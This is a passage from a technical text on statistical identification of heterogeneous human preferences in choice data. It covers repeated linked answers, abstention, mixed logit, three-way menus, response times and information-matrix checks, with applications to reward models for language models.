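Recording which choices came from the same person can reveal differences in preferences that pooled choices and market shares hide. Earlier, a population split between weights of +2 and −2 on formality produced the same 50–50 comparisons as an indifferent one. Suppose a developer now shows each person the same pair of answers twice, one of them a unit more formal than the other. In the split population, half the people choose the formal answer 88% of the time and half choose it 12% of the time. The chance that a person gives the same answer twice is therefore

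$$0.88^2 + 0.12^2 \approx 0.79$$

for everyone. In the indifferent population it is 50%. With only a dozen people, the difference between 79% and 50% is already about twice the sampling error, whereas no number of anonymous comparisons would distinguish the two populations.

The two choices can be about different pairs. In Fishburn's example, we could tell the populations apart if the same person chose once between the two correct answers and once between the two wrong answers.

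### What a third or fourth answer adds

Let $P$ be a person's probability of choosing option A over option B, which varies from person to person. If everyone answers the question $m$ times, the chance that a randomly selected person chooses A on $k$ particular occasions and B on the others is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P^k(1-P)^{m-k}\big]$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves only the averages $\mathbb{E}[P], \mathbb{E}[P^2], \dots, \mathbb{E}[P^m]$, the first $m$ moments of $P$. So $m$ answers per person determine these moments and nothing else about how $P$ varies.

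Two answers from each person can still fail to show which option has the higher average reward. In the 70–30 population, the average gap is −0.2, in B's favour. In another population, half the people value A above B by 1.65 and half value B above A by 1.31, so the average gap is +0.17, in A's favour. In both populations, A gets 52.6% of the choices and 70% of people give the same answer twice. A third answer distinguishes them, because 27% of people choose A all three times in the 70–30 population and 30% do in the other. Detecting that difference would take about 1,100 people.

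Unlimited answers from each person would determine the distribution of $P$, which the logistic formula would convert into a distribution of reward gaps. But no fixed number of answers per person determines the average gap unless the analyst can bound the gaps, because very strong preferences all produce nearly the same answers.

*Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (Seror, 2026) shows how differences between people emerge in real data as records get longer. The method repeatedly draws a few choices from each person's record and sorts people into groups whose combined choices a single set of preferences could explain. It then measures how often two people look compatible as a pair and how often they end up in the same group. Among 686 people choosing between lotteries, the gap between these frequencies was 0.38 with one choice per person and 0.94 with ten. At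 ten choices, nearly every pair looked compatible in isolation, but hardly any pair shared a group. Some of the increase may reflect mistakes rather than different tastes, since longer records give people with similar tastes more chances to contradict each other.

### Disagreement, noise and having no preference

A 50–50 split could also arise because people have no preference but the interface requires them to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what can be learned about this possibility from different kinds of data. In their model, a person shown responses A and B may prefer A, prefer B, or have no preference. "No preference" includes ties, refusals and responses that she can't compare. If she has no preference but must choose, she picks each response with probability 1/2.

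Define a person's lean as the probability that she prefers A minus the probability that she prefers B. Three numbers then describe the population:

- $\mu$, the average lean
- $v$, the variance of the lean across people, which Saravanan and colleagues call persistent disagreement
- $a$, the average probability of having no preference

The share of anonymous choices that go to A is $(1+\mu)/2$, so these data determine $\mu$. They restrict the other two numbers only by

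$$a \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad v \le 1 - a - \mu^2$$

Both limits hold because a person who has no preference with some probability can lean either way by at most the remaining probability. Averaging this bound over people gives the limit on $a$. The square of a lean is no larger than its absolute value, so averaging the squares gives the limit on $v$. Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within the limits is possible.

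Suppose A gets 70% of the choices, so $\mu$ is 0.4. Everyone might choose A with probability 70%, or 70% of people might always prefer A and 30% always prefer B. A third possibility is that 60% have no preference and split evenly, while the other 40% all prefer A. A developer might average out the noise in the first case, personalise the system in the second, and ask a better question in the third, but cannot tell from anonymous choices which response is appropriate.

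Asking the same person twice determines $v$. Code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and call her two answers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. Given her lean $L$, the answers are independent and each has an average of $L$, so their product has an average of $L^2$. Averaging over people and subtracting $\mu^2$ gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = \mathbb{E}[L^2] - \mu^2 = v$$

The same result gives a simple rule for comparing disagreement between people with disagreement within a person:

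$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person disagrees with herself}) = \frac{v}{2}$$

In the population split over formality, two people disagree 50% of the time and a person disagrees with herself 21% of the time. The difference is 29 percentage points, so $v$ is 0.58.

$v$ can be positive even if nobody prefers B. Suppose half the labellers choose A 90% of the time, and the other half hurry and choose at random. On average, two labellers then disagree 42% of the time and one labeller disagrees with herself 34% of the time, so $v$ is 0.16. Personalising the system would be pointless here, because the only lasting difference between the labellers is how careful they are. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that lasting differences may come from sources other than values, such as different interpretations of the task.

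### Letting people abstain

Repeated answers do not determine $a$. When $\mu$ is 0 and $v$ is 0.58, as in the split population, between 0% and 42% of responses could come from people with no preference. More repetitions in that population would narrow this range by showing that each person chooses one answer 88% of the time. But a person could do that by preferring that answer 76% of the time and tossing a coin otherwise, so even unlimited repetition would leave a range from 0% to 24%.

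With a "no preference" button, the analyst can measure $a$ directly as the share of people who press it. The analyst can also calculate $\mu$ as the share who choose A minus the share who choose B. The button doesn't reveal $v$, so determining all three numbers requires linked answers as well. Separate buttons for ties and for responses that can't be compared also show how common each is. If people can abstain in both of two linked answers, the analyst can learn how much the tendency to abstain varies between people, and whether those who abstain more also lean in a particular direction.

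All this assumes that people press the button exactly when they have no preference. Labellers who are paid by the task might also press it to save effort.

The assumption that people with no preference choose as if by tossing a fair coin also matters. Suppose they always choose whichever response appears first. If A always appears first and gets 70% of the choices, 40% of people may have no preference, with the rest evenly divided. Then $\mu$ is 0, whereas the fair-coin assumption would give 0.4. Saravanan and colleagues show that when such a bias is possible, anonymous forced choices no longer determine even the average lean. Randomising the order would remove this bias, but not others, such as a habit of choosing the longer response when in doubt.

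The researchers tested their results only on simulated data. The main test used 360 questions, divided equally among three kinds: mostly noise, mostly persistent disagreement, and mostly no preference. All three kinds had the same set of average leans, so a rule based on anonymous choices did no better than chance, identifying the right kind a third of the time. Adding linked pairs of answers separated only persistent disagreement from the other two kinds, and adding abstentions instead separated only no preference. Distinguishing all three kinds required both additions.

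The simulations follow the model exactly, so they check the mathematics but not whether people behave as the model assumes. They also used more data than most datasets contain, with 512 anonymous answers and up to 64 linked pairs per question. Even with 64 pairs, the estimate of $v$ is typically off by about 0.12. The "noise" questions had a $v$ of 0.02 and the cutoff for disagreement was 0.15, so roughly one in seven of them would still be misclassified as disagreement. The paper's guarantee of a 95% chance of classifying all 360 questions correctly requires about 20,000 linked pairs per question, although this is a cautious upper estimate.

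### When people remember their first answer

The covariance formula requires a person's second answer to be independent of her first, given her preferences. Memory would break this. Suppose everyone is indifferent to formality, but 58% of the time people recall their earlier answer and repeat it for the sake of consistency. They then give the same answer twice with probability

$$0.58 + 0.42 \times 0.5 = 0.79$$

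This is the same figure as for the split population. The developer would conclude that people disagree strongly when in fact they are all indifferent. The developer could make the opposite error if people get bored and deliberately vary their answers.

Developers can reduce the effect of memory by waiting before they repeat a question, asking other questions in between, and swapping the order of the responses. If people repeat their earlier choices less often after longer delays, the cause could be fading memory or changing tastes. Developers can also use a new pair of answers with the same difference in formality. People then have no earlier choice about that pair to recall, but this method assumes that formality is the only relevant difference between the answers.

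Economists assume the same kind of independence when they fit mixed logit models to repeated choices. *Mixed Logit Models*, a set of NYU Stern lecture slides, treats a person's choices as independent once we know that person's parameters.

### Correcting a reward model with pairs of labels

Pairs of labels from the same person can also reduce the error that arises when a developer fits one reward model to people who disagree. If $g$ is a person's reward gap and $\bar g$ the average, Shirali and colleagues approximate the average choice probability more closely by adding a term from a Taylor series:

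$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(g)] \approx \sigma(\bar g) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar g)\operatorname{Var}(g)$$

Standard training keeps only $\sigma(\bar g)$. The extra term depends on how much the gaps vary across people, which the developer can estimate from linked labels. Let $J_1$ be the probability that a person chooses A both times and $J_2$ the probability that she chooses A and then B. Their sum is A's share of the choices, so

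$$\operatorname{Var}(g) \approx \frac{J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar g)^2}$$

The numerator is the variance of people's choice probabilities, and the denominator converts it into a variance of reward gaps.

For example, suppose half the people value A above B by 2 and the rest are indifferent, so the average gap is 1. A gets 69% of the choices, which standard training converts into a gap of 0.80. The variance of choice probabilities across people, estimated from linked labels, is 0.036. Putting this variance into the formulas and taking the solution closest to 0.80 gives 1.01, so the correction removes nearly all the error.

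The correction works less well when preferences are strong. If half the people value A above B by 4 instead of 2, A gets 74% of the choices. But with the variance that linked labels would show, the corrected formula gives at most 69% for any positive average gap. It gives 74% only at an average gap of about −3.2, while the true average is 2. A Taylor series is accurate only when people's gaps are fairly close to the average, so the correction can fail in the populations where it is most needed.

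Shirali and colleagues build the correction into direct preference optimisation. The data rarely include the same person answering exactly the same question twice, so they train a separate model to predict how likely one person is to give a particular pair of answers to any two questions, and then use the same question for both. If the data contain no such repetitions, this is an extrapolation.

They tested the method in a simulation with 40 prompts, 40 possible responses and three equally common types of people. Standard training favoured a compromise response, although two others had higher average rewards. With the correction, the system favoured those two. Making the correction stronger than the theory implies it should be brought the system even closer to the best policy.

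### Estimating one person's preferences from a few choices

A developer who wants to adapt a chatbot to each user needs to estimate each person's weight, as well as how much people vary. Suppose each person answers the formality question three times. Someone who chooses the formal answer twice has log-odds of $\ln 2$, giving an estimated weight of 0.69. Someone who chooses it all three times has infinite log-odds and gets an infinite estimated weight, like the perfectly consistent traveller earlier. In the split population, 69% of people would give three identical answers, although everybody's weight is only +2 or −2.

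Hierarchical models avoid infinite estimates by using other people's choices to judge which weights are plausible. Revelt and Train (1998), in *Mixed Logit With Repeated Choices*, applied such a model to households buying appliances, some of which came with rebates or loans for greater efficiency. Let $y_{nt}$ be person $n$'s choice on occasion $t$, and let $f(w \mid \theta)$ be the distribution of weights in the population, with unknown parameters $\theta$. The probability of all the choices is

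$$\prod_n \int \Big[\prod_t P(y_{nt} \mid w)\Big] f(w \mid \theta)\, dw$$

All of a person's choices appear inside the same integral because they depend on the same weights. With anonymous data, each choice would have its own integral, and the information about which choices came from the same person would be lost.

In Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, the same economists estimate the tastes of individual customers choosing an electricity supplier. They begin by finding the parameters $\theta$ that best explain everyone's choices. They then use Bayes' rule to work out which weights are likely for a particular customer:

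$$p(w \mid y_n, \theta) \propto f(w \mid \theta)\prod_t P(y_{nt} \mid w)$$

Woerman teaches this as a standard use of mixed logit in the lecture slides *Individual-Level Coefficients*. A customer who has made no choices is assigned the population distribution. As she makes more choices, they get more weight and the population distribution gets less.

With few choices, the answer can depend mostly on the family of distributions that the analyst assumed. Here are three populations and the average weight each implies for a person who has chosen the formal answer three times out of three:

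| Distribution of weights in the population | Her estimated weight |
|---|---|
| Half at +2 and half at −2 | 2.0 |
| Normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 42% at 0, 29% at +10 and 29% at −10 | 8.5 |

All three populations produce the same data when everybody answers this question three times. Their choice probabilities have the same mean and variance and are symmetric around one half, so the first three moments agree. Surveying more people would not help the analyst choose between 2.0 and 8.5. A fourth answer from each person would help slightly, because 60% of people give four identical answers in the first population in the table and 63% do in the last. Detecting that gap would take about 1,000 people. Varying the difference in formality between questions would be more informative, since people with a weight of 10 respond even to small differences.

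If a person's range of plausible weights under the model is nearly as wide as the range in the whole population, her own choices have added little to the estimate. Her estimate also warrants caution if it changes a lot when the analyst assumes a different family of distributions. A chart of individual estimates can misrepresent how weights vary across the population. If everyone answers the same two-option question three times, each person can pick the first option zero, one, two or three times, so the chart would show at most four different weights however much people vary.

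*Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off for language models. A reward model trained on one person's data would be too imprecise, while a single model for everyone would ignore their differences. The paper proposes either learning a common set of features from everybody's comparisons, so that each person needs only a few weights of their own, or sorting people into groups that share a reward model. Both methods assume something about what people have in common instead of assuming a particular distribution.

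### Datasets that record who answered

*PRISM-X* (2026) notes that few datasets are suitable for learning personal preferences. It uses PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and 1,500 people. Participants began each conversation by writing a prompt and rating up to four responses on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Four ratings imply six comparisons, but these aren't independent choices. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) explains that every rating carries a pseudonymous identifier linking it to a detailed profile of the participant.

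The Community Alignment dataset has longer records of actual comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made a median of 67 comparisons each. Their instructions were to follow their own opinions instead of an external standard. By contrast, the LM Arena data described earlier had fewer than three votes per user on average.

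Some datasets include individual answers but offer little means of linking those given by the same person. HelpSteer2, a set of ratings of chatbot responses, originally contained only the average of five people's scores, but a later version includes the individual scores, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). These show how much people disagree about each response. To learn whether the disagreement persists across responses, an analyst would also need to know which scores came from the same annotator.

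Even when several choices can be linked to the same person, they are usually answers to different questions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that in many open datasets each annotator rates a different set of responses. In one dataset it used, most comparisons had only one labeller, so the researchers had to discard those comparisons to measure disagreement.

The formulas for repeated answers therefore don't apply directly to most of these data, and the analyst needs a model of what different questions have in common. If formality were the only attribute that mattered and the options typically differed by one unit of it, the analyst could use 67 comparisons to estimate a nearly indifferent person's weight on formality with a typical error of about 0.24. But 67 comparisons are too few to estimate thousands of weights separately for each person.

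### The privacy cost of linking

A long record of choices can identify a person even under a pseudonym. Eleven independent yes-or-no questions on which people are evenly split have 2,048 possible sets of answers, more than the number of people in PRISM. Someone who already knew a participant's views on that many questions could probably find their record and read the rest of it. The risk is greater when the record includes a profile. PRISM's participants gave their demographic details, described their values in their own words, and discussed controversial subjects.

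A developer can often give analysts what they need from linked choices without publishing whole histories. To calculate $v$, analysts need only know how many people chose A twice, B twice, or one of each, so the developer could release these three totals for each question and delete the identifiers. To link answers to different questions, the developer could release them in separate pairs, each with its own temporary code. This would preserve the correlations between questions but make it harder to reconstruct anyone's full record. Hierarchical models need all of a person's choices together, but the developer could fit the model privately and publish only the estimated distribution of preferences. Outside researchers then couldn't check how much that distribution depended on the developer's assumptions.

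## Asking for more than a choice between two options

A developer who cannot link choices to people can still detect disagreement by asking a richer question. The population split between weights of +2 and −2 on formality answers every two-option comparison 50–50, just as an indifferent population does. Suppose each person instead makes one anonymous choice among three answers, one of them a unit more formal than the other two. The share of the split population that chooses the formal answer is

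$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2}+2} \approx 42.5\%$$

In the indifferent population it is 33.3%.

To see where the difference comes from, let the formal answer differ from the others by $x$. Against one neutral answer, a person with weight $w$ chooses it with probability $\sigma(wx)$. Against two, the probability is $\sigma(wx - \ln 2)$, because two equal rivals are as hard to beat as one rival with a head start of $\ln 2$. Averaging over people and expanding in powers of $x$ gives

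$$\text{one rival:}\quad \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\mathbb{E}[w]\,x + 0\cdot\mathbb{E}[w^2]\,x^2 + \dots$$

$$\text{two rivals:}\quad \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{9}\mathbb{E}[w]\,x + \tfrac{1}{27}\mathbb{E}[w^2]\,x^2 + \dots$$

The logistic curve has no curvature at a probability of one half, so people with opposite weights cancel out. It bends upwards at one third, so a weight of +2 raises the probability from 33% to 79%, while −2 lowers it only to 6%.

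The three-option share alone doesn't prove that people disagree. If everybody had a weight of 0.39, the formal answer would also get 42.5%, but it would then win 60% of its two-option comparisons. The developer therefore needs both kinds of question.

Other questions also distinguish the two populations. The last column of the table shows roughly how many people must answer before the difference reaches twice the sampling error.

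| Question | Split population | Indifferent population | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite of three (formality 1, 0, 0): share choosing the formal answer | 42.5% | 33.3% | 105 |
| Ranking of the same three: share placing the formal answer second | 15% | 33.3% | 26 |
| Favourite of three (formality 1, 0, −1): share choosing the middle answer | 12% | 33.3% | 19 |
| Same pair asked twice: share giving the same answer | 79% | 50% | 12 |

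A ranking of three answers is more informative than a favourite alone because it contains two linked choices by the same person, first from all three answers and then from the remaining two. Ranking also takes more effort than picking a favourite, and reading three long answers takes about 50% longer than reading two.

### When two options resemble each other

An indifferent population could also produce the 42.5% if the two neutral answers were nearly identical. If nobody could tell them apart, people would in effect choose between formal and neutral, and the formal answer would get half the choices. The logit model rules this out by assuming that the noise in each option is independent.

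*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis et al., 2026) drops that assumption. In its correlated probit model, a randomly selected person's rewards for $n$ options, including the noise, follow a joint normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If the rewards for all three answers have the same mean and variance, and the formal answer's reward is independent of the others, then a correlation of 0.78 between the two neutral answers' rewards gives the formal answer 42.5% of the choices. The correlation could reflect lasting tastes or a passing mood, and we cannot tell which from one choice per person.

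Choices don't determine the level or scale of rewards, so Cherapanamjeri and colleagues require the means and each row of $\Sigma$ to sum to zero and the variances to sum to $n$. They prove that with three or more options, infinitely many values of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ still fit all the pairwise shares. With three options, there are four free parameters but only three pairwise shares, and with $n$ options there are $n-2$ more free parameters than shares. If the means are all equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever $\Sigma$ is.

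Best-of-three choices fill the gap. As in Falmagne's calculation, subtracting them from the pairwise shares shows how common each ranking of three options $i$, $j$ and $k$ is. The analyst can then recover the parameters in four steps:

1. The share of people who prefer $i$ to $j$ gives the mean reward gap divided by its standard deviation.
2. The shares of the rankings then give the correlations between the gaps.
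3. The gap between $i$ and $k$ is the sum of the other two gaps. Their standard deviations therefore behave like the sides of a triangle whose angles depend on the correlations, and the angles determine the ratios of the sides.
4. Two triples that share a pair of options must agree on the spread of that pair's gap, which puts all the triples on one scale.

The first step uses pairwise shares. With only three options, best-of-three choices supply just two independent numbers, so they would not be enough alone.

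To estimate every mean and covariance to within $\varepsilon$, the method needs a number of three-way rankings that grows as $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that no method can improve much on this growth. But their guarantee contains the factor $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is the probability of the rarest ranking. Since $\gamma$ cannot exceed one sixth, this factor is at least about $5 \times 10^{18}$, so the guarantee is useless for planning a survey.

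In their simulations, models predicted a person's choice between two options from her ranking of four others. In one case with equal means and correlated rewards, a probit model fitted to pairs was right 50% of the time, while one fitted to best-of-three choices was right 79%. Fitting to pairs also produced spurious correlations, and the estimates could depend on where the fitting algorithm started. When the means differed, however, the model fitted to pairs sometimes did just as well. In one such case, both models were right 95% of the time.

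The results on real data are less impressive. The researchers constructed best-of-three choices from existing ratings and rankings of sushi, jokes and films. In all 16 versions of these datasets, the best-of-three probit was one to five percentage points more accurate than the pairwise probit. But an ordinary logit model, which predicts the same choice for everybody, matched the best-of-three probit to the nearest point in 14 of the 16. The best-of-three probit was two points better in one of the others and one point worse in the other. The researchers explain that some items are simply more popular than others, so accounting for correlations improves predictions little.

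Correlations matter more when choosing a set of options. The logit model's best two-item sushi menu was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to the same people. The best-of-three probit replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals to people who like tuna less. This menu included the favourite sushi of more people in the test data.

### One choice from three, or two linked choices

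*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) applies the three-option idea to language models. It assumes a mixed logit model in which each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and proves that one binary comparison per person cannot determine the distribution of weights. The proof uses the same cancellation as in the split population.

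If each person instead picks a favourite from three responses, the theorem of Fox and colleagues described earlier implies that the distribution is identifiable. The same conditions apply, including that the weights lie in a finite range and the features vary continuously. The third response helps in the same way as the reference option did there. No derivative of the logistic function is zero at $-\ln 2$, so varying $x$ reveals the averages of both even and odd powers of $w$.

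The requirement that the features be known is hard to meet, because a neural reward model has to learn them from the same data. Chidambaram and colleagues note that their algorithm for training a mixture of language models works with any reward function, but their identification result covers only rewards that are weighted sums of features.

They also claim that binary comparisons remain insufficient with any finite number of answers per person. Their lemma covers only one answer, and the broader claim is false under the conditions of Fox and colleagues' theorem. Suppose each person answers two linked questions, with attribute differences $x_1$ and $x_2$, and code the answers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ as +1 or −1. Then

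$$\mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2] = \tfrac{1}{4}\mathbb{E}[w^2]\,x_1x_2 - \tfrac{1}{48}\mathbb{E}[w^4]\,(x_1^3x_2 + x_1x_2^3) + \dots$$

A developer can learn the averages of odd powers of $w$ from single comparisons, and the averages of even powers from the product of two linked answers. The developer can therefore recover the distribution either by adding a third option or by linking two binary answers.

Larger menus may not help if we don't assume a formula for rewards. Fishburn's two chatbot populations gave the same choice shares on every menu, but asking each person to rank all four answers would distinguish them.

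### How long people take to decide

A developer can also keep the two-option question and record how long each person takes to answer. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Federico Echenique and colleagues show that choices and response times together can determine the average reward gap between the options, even when each person makes only one anonymous choice.

They use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. A person's evidence starts at zero and drifts towards one option at an average speed $v$, her reward gap, while fluctuating randomly. She chooses A when the evidence reaches $b$ and B when it reaches $-b$, so a larger $b$ means more caution. The probability of choosing A and the average time $T$ are

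$$P(\text{A}) = \sigma(2bv), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b\tanh(bv)}{v}$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a scale of $2b$. In the table, $b$ is one half, so the scale is 1, and time is scaled so that an indifferent person takes 10 seconds on average to choose.

| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 1 | 73% | 9.2 seconds |
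| 3 | 95% | 6.0 seconds |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.0 seconds |

Increasing the reward gap from 3 to 10 hardly affects choices but cuts the average response time by two-thirds. Response times therefore still show differences in preference strength where the logistic curve has flattened.

Response times distinguish the 70–30 population, in which option A got 52.6% of the choices although B had the higher average reward, from the population in which everyone slightly preferred A. When everyone slightly prefers A, people who choose A and people who choose B take equally long, because a person's response time is independent of her choice given the gap between her rewards for the two options. In the 70–30 population, those who choose A take 9.2 seconds on average and those who choose B take 7.3, because B's supporters have stronger preferences.

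To estimate the average gap, Echenique and colleagues convert each response time $t$ into a weight $w_b(t)$, with a positive sign if the person chose A and a negative sign if she chose B. With the settings in the table, the weight is 8.0 for an answer after 2 seconds, 2.0 after 5 seconds, 0.3 after 10 seconds, and less than 0.01 after 20 seconds. They prove that the average of these signed weights equals the average reward gap, whatever the distribution of gaps. In the 70–30 population, with about 1,700 choices, the estimate of −0.2 would be twice the size of its sampling error. The earlier method, which relied on nearly identical answers, needed about 41,000. When options have known attributes, a linear regression of the signed weights on the attribute differences recovers the average preference weights.

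In principle, the model can recover the whole distribution of gaps, because the times show how many people have each strength of preference and the choices at each strength show how many of those people favour A. But this calculation would be very sensitive to sampling error.

The developer must also estimate $b$. Over a very short time, drift hardly moves the evidence, so the rarity of extremely fast answers shows how far the evidence has to move. This estimate converges slowly. With the paper's settings, increasing the number of choices from 10,000 to a million reduces the estimate's main bias by less than half.

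In simulations that followed the model, the error of the choice-only estimate stopped shrinking as the sample grew, while that of the response-time estimate kept falling. The researchers then tested both estimates on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They treated the choices as anonymous and tried to recover the direction of the average weights on money and delay. With 5,000 choices, the response-time estimate was about 4 degrees from the target, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for the choice-only estimate.

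This evidence is encouraging but limited. Only two weights had to be estimated, and the choice-only method was already close to the target. The target also came from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices, after excluding two people who always chose the same way. Those two may have had some of the strongest preferences. Standard datasets for training language models do not record response times, so the method has not been tested on them.

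### When speed measures something else

Reading time is the most obvious problem with long chatbot answers. If reading added 5 seconds to a 2-second decision, the weight in the example would fall from 8.0 to 0.9. Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate and subtract a delay that is the same for everyone, but leave open the case where the delay varies randomly. For answers of different lengths, they suggest including length as an attribute that affects the drift. This doesn't seem to solve the problem, because a change in drift pushes people towards one option, whereas extra reading delays them whichever option they prefer.

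People also differ in caution, and the estimate of $b$ converges to the value for the least cautious person, so the method underestimates the strength of more cautious people's preferences. The developer can estimate $b$ separately for groups defined by, say, the type of task, but not for each person from a single answer. Differences in thinking speed cause a similar error. Someone who thinks four times as fast as another person may make exactly the same choices in a quarter of the time, and the method would wrongly infer that she has stronger preferences.

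Inattention is harder to handle because it can look like strong or weak preference. *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives the example of an attentive user who favours one model's answers 60% of the time. Choices alone can't distinguish this user from one who always favours that model's answers but pays attention only a fifth of the time and otherwise chooses at random. Using response times could make the problem worse, since a labeller who clicks without reading gives fast answers, which get large weights. Random clicks would add noise but cancel on average, while a habit of clicking the first answer would look like a strong preference for it.

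### Asking how strong the preference is

A more direct approach is to ask people whether they prefer an answer slightly or strongly. Suppose that in the 70–30 population, people with a gap of 1 say "slightly", scored as 1, and people with a gap of 3 say "strongly", scored as 3. A's average score is then −0.49, so B correctly ranks higher, even though A still wins most comparisons.

Yet Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove that discarding such grades can make a ranking more accurate. In their model, an answer $k$ is positive if the person prefers the first option and negative if she prefers the second, and its size is the grade. For a reward gap $\gamma$,

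$$P(Y = k) \propto \exp\big(\phi(\operatorname{sign}(k)\,\gamma)\big)\,\exp\big(\psi(k)\big)$$

The function $\phi$ increases with the gap, while $\psi$ depends only on the grade. When an analyst ranks options by adding up scores and has enough comparisons, using only the sign of each answer provably gives fewer errors than using the grades.

The result follows from the strong assumption that the probability splits into two separate factors, which makes the grade independent of the gap. Somebody with an enormous preference is then no more likely to say "strongly" than somebody who is nearly indifferent. Using the grades therefore multiplies each vote by a random number that contains no information about the gap. For example, if 70% of answers score 1 and 30% score 2, and people prefer the better option 60% of the time, using the grades increases the number of comparisons needed for the same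 precision by about 13%.

Xu and colleagues support their model with basketball results, film ratings and GPT-4's ratings of chatbot answers, where large differences are rarer than small ones. But that pattern would also appear if most gaps between options were small and people graded them accurately. In basketball, a strong team presumably beats a weak team by more points than it beats an equal one. The theorem is a good reason to discard grades that labellers assign haphazardly, but not grades that track the strength of their preferences. A developer could check which kind they have by testing whether labellers choose "strongly" more often on pairs where nearly everyone agrees.

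Even informative grades may not be comparable between people. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) gives the example of one user who rates three films 1, 4 and 7 out of 10, and another who rates the same films 7, 8 and 9. They rank the films identically, but the first user's ratings are three times as far apart, so she would have three times as much influence on an average of the differences. The developer could rescale each person's ratings to the same spread, but this requires several ratings from each person and would erase any real difference in how much they care.

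## Checking whether the data identify the preferences claimed

Suppose a developer fits a reward model to a million anonymous comparisons of chatbot answers, finds a weight of zero on formality, and concludes that users don't care about it. We can check whether the data support this conclusion without knowing what users want. The five checks below apply to both finished studies and plans for collecting data.

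### State the target and the observation

The developer should first write down which quantity the claim is about and what one row of the dataset contains. "Users don't care about formality" could mean that the average weight is zero or that everyone's weight is zero. Each row here contains two answers and one choice, with no record of who made it. Such data can identify the average weight under the conditions described earlier, but they can't show that everyone's weight is zero, because a population split evenly between weights of +2 and −2 would produce the same comparisons.

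The claim might instead be a forecast, such as the share of users who would choose a formal answer over two neutral ones. Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*, study forecasts for menus that don't appear in the data. They calculate the lowest and highest shares compatible with the choices people did make. If every two-option comparison splits 50–50 and each person follows a logit model, the formal answer's share could be anything from a third to almost a half. It is a third if everyone is indifferent, and approaches a half if half the people strongly prefer the formal answer and the rest strongly prefer the neutral ones.

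A target that matches a known identification result passes this check, but the result's assumptions may still be false. For example, the average weight is identifiable only if formality affects rewards in the way the developer assumes.

### Test the information matrix

The information matrix extends Fisher information to several parameters at once. For parameters $\theta$ and data $X$, it is

$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\nabla^2 \log p(X \mid \theta)\big]$$

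It measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves as the parameters change. In a Bradley-Terry model with preference weights $w$, if people make $n_m$ choices from menu $m$, whose list of attribute differences is $x_m$, the matrix is

$$I(w) = \sum_m n_m\, p_m(1-p_m)\, x_m x_m^\top, \qquad p_m = \sigma(x_m \cdot w)$$

The matrix is singular if the weights can change in some direction without affecting any choice probability. Since $p_m(1-p_m)$ is always positive, whether the matrix is singular depends only on the menus, so the developer can test for it before asking anyone a question. *D-optimal Designs for Multinomial Logistic Models* (2017) proves a similar condition for a wider class of models. *Fast Estimation of Multinomial Logit Models* (2014) describes software that checks the data for attributes that always vary together.

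A nearly singular matrix is harder to judge. The traveller whose two menus offered a £1 saving for a delay of 10 or 9.5 minutes has weights of −1 on cost and −2 on time, with delay measured in tens of minutes. After 100 choices on each menu, the matrix has eigenvalues of 78 and 0.013. The standard error in each eigenvector's direction is one over the square root of its eigenvalue, which gives 0.11 and 8.8. Each weight then has a standard error of about 6. Reducing the error in the time weight to 0.2 would take about 100,000 choices on each menu.

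*Modeling double bounded data based on correlated gamma random variables* (2026), which concerns a different kind of statistical model, instead uses a fixed cutoff of one million for the condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. But the condition number depends on the units. In the traveller's case it is about 6,100 with delay in tens of minutes, 148,000 in minutes and 520 million in seconds. Standard errors are a better guide because we can compare them with the size of the weights.

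The check is useful only if the model includes the preferences the developer claims to identify. A model with a single weight on formality passes easily, since a million comparisons of answers one unit apart in formality would estimate that weight with a standard error of 0.002. But the developer's model might instead give half the people a weight of $d$ and the other half $-d$, where $d$ is zero or more. Every comparison then splits 50–50 whatever $d$ is, so the data contain no information about $d$.

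A quantity can be identifiable even when the Fisher information about it is zero. If each person answers the same question twice, the chance of giving the same answer is about $\frac12 + d^2/8$ for small $d$. This probability has zero slope at $d = 0$, so the information there is zero, yet each positive $d$ produces a different distribution of answers. Escanciano explains that ordinary Fisher information can't distinguish irregular identification, where the data determine a quantity but estimates converge slowly, from no identification.

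Passing the test shows only that no nearby parameter values fit equally well. Suppose everyone has the same weight, and the dataset records only whether each person gave the same answer twice. A weight of +2 passes the test because the information there is positive, but a weight of −2 fits equally well, since both imply that 79% of people repeat their answer.

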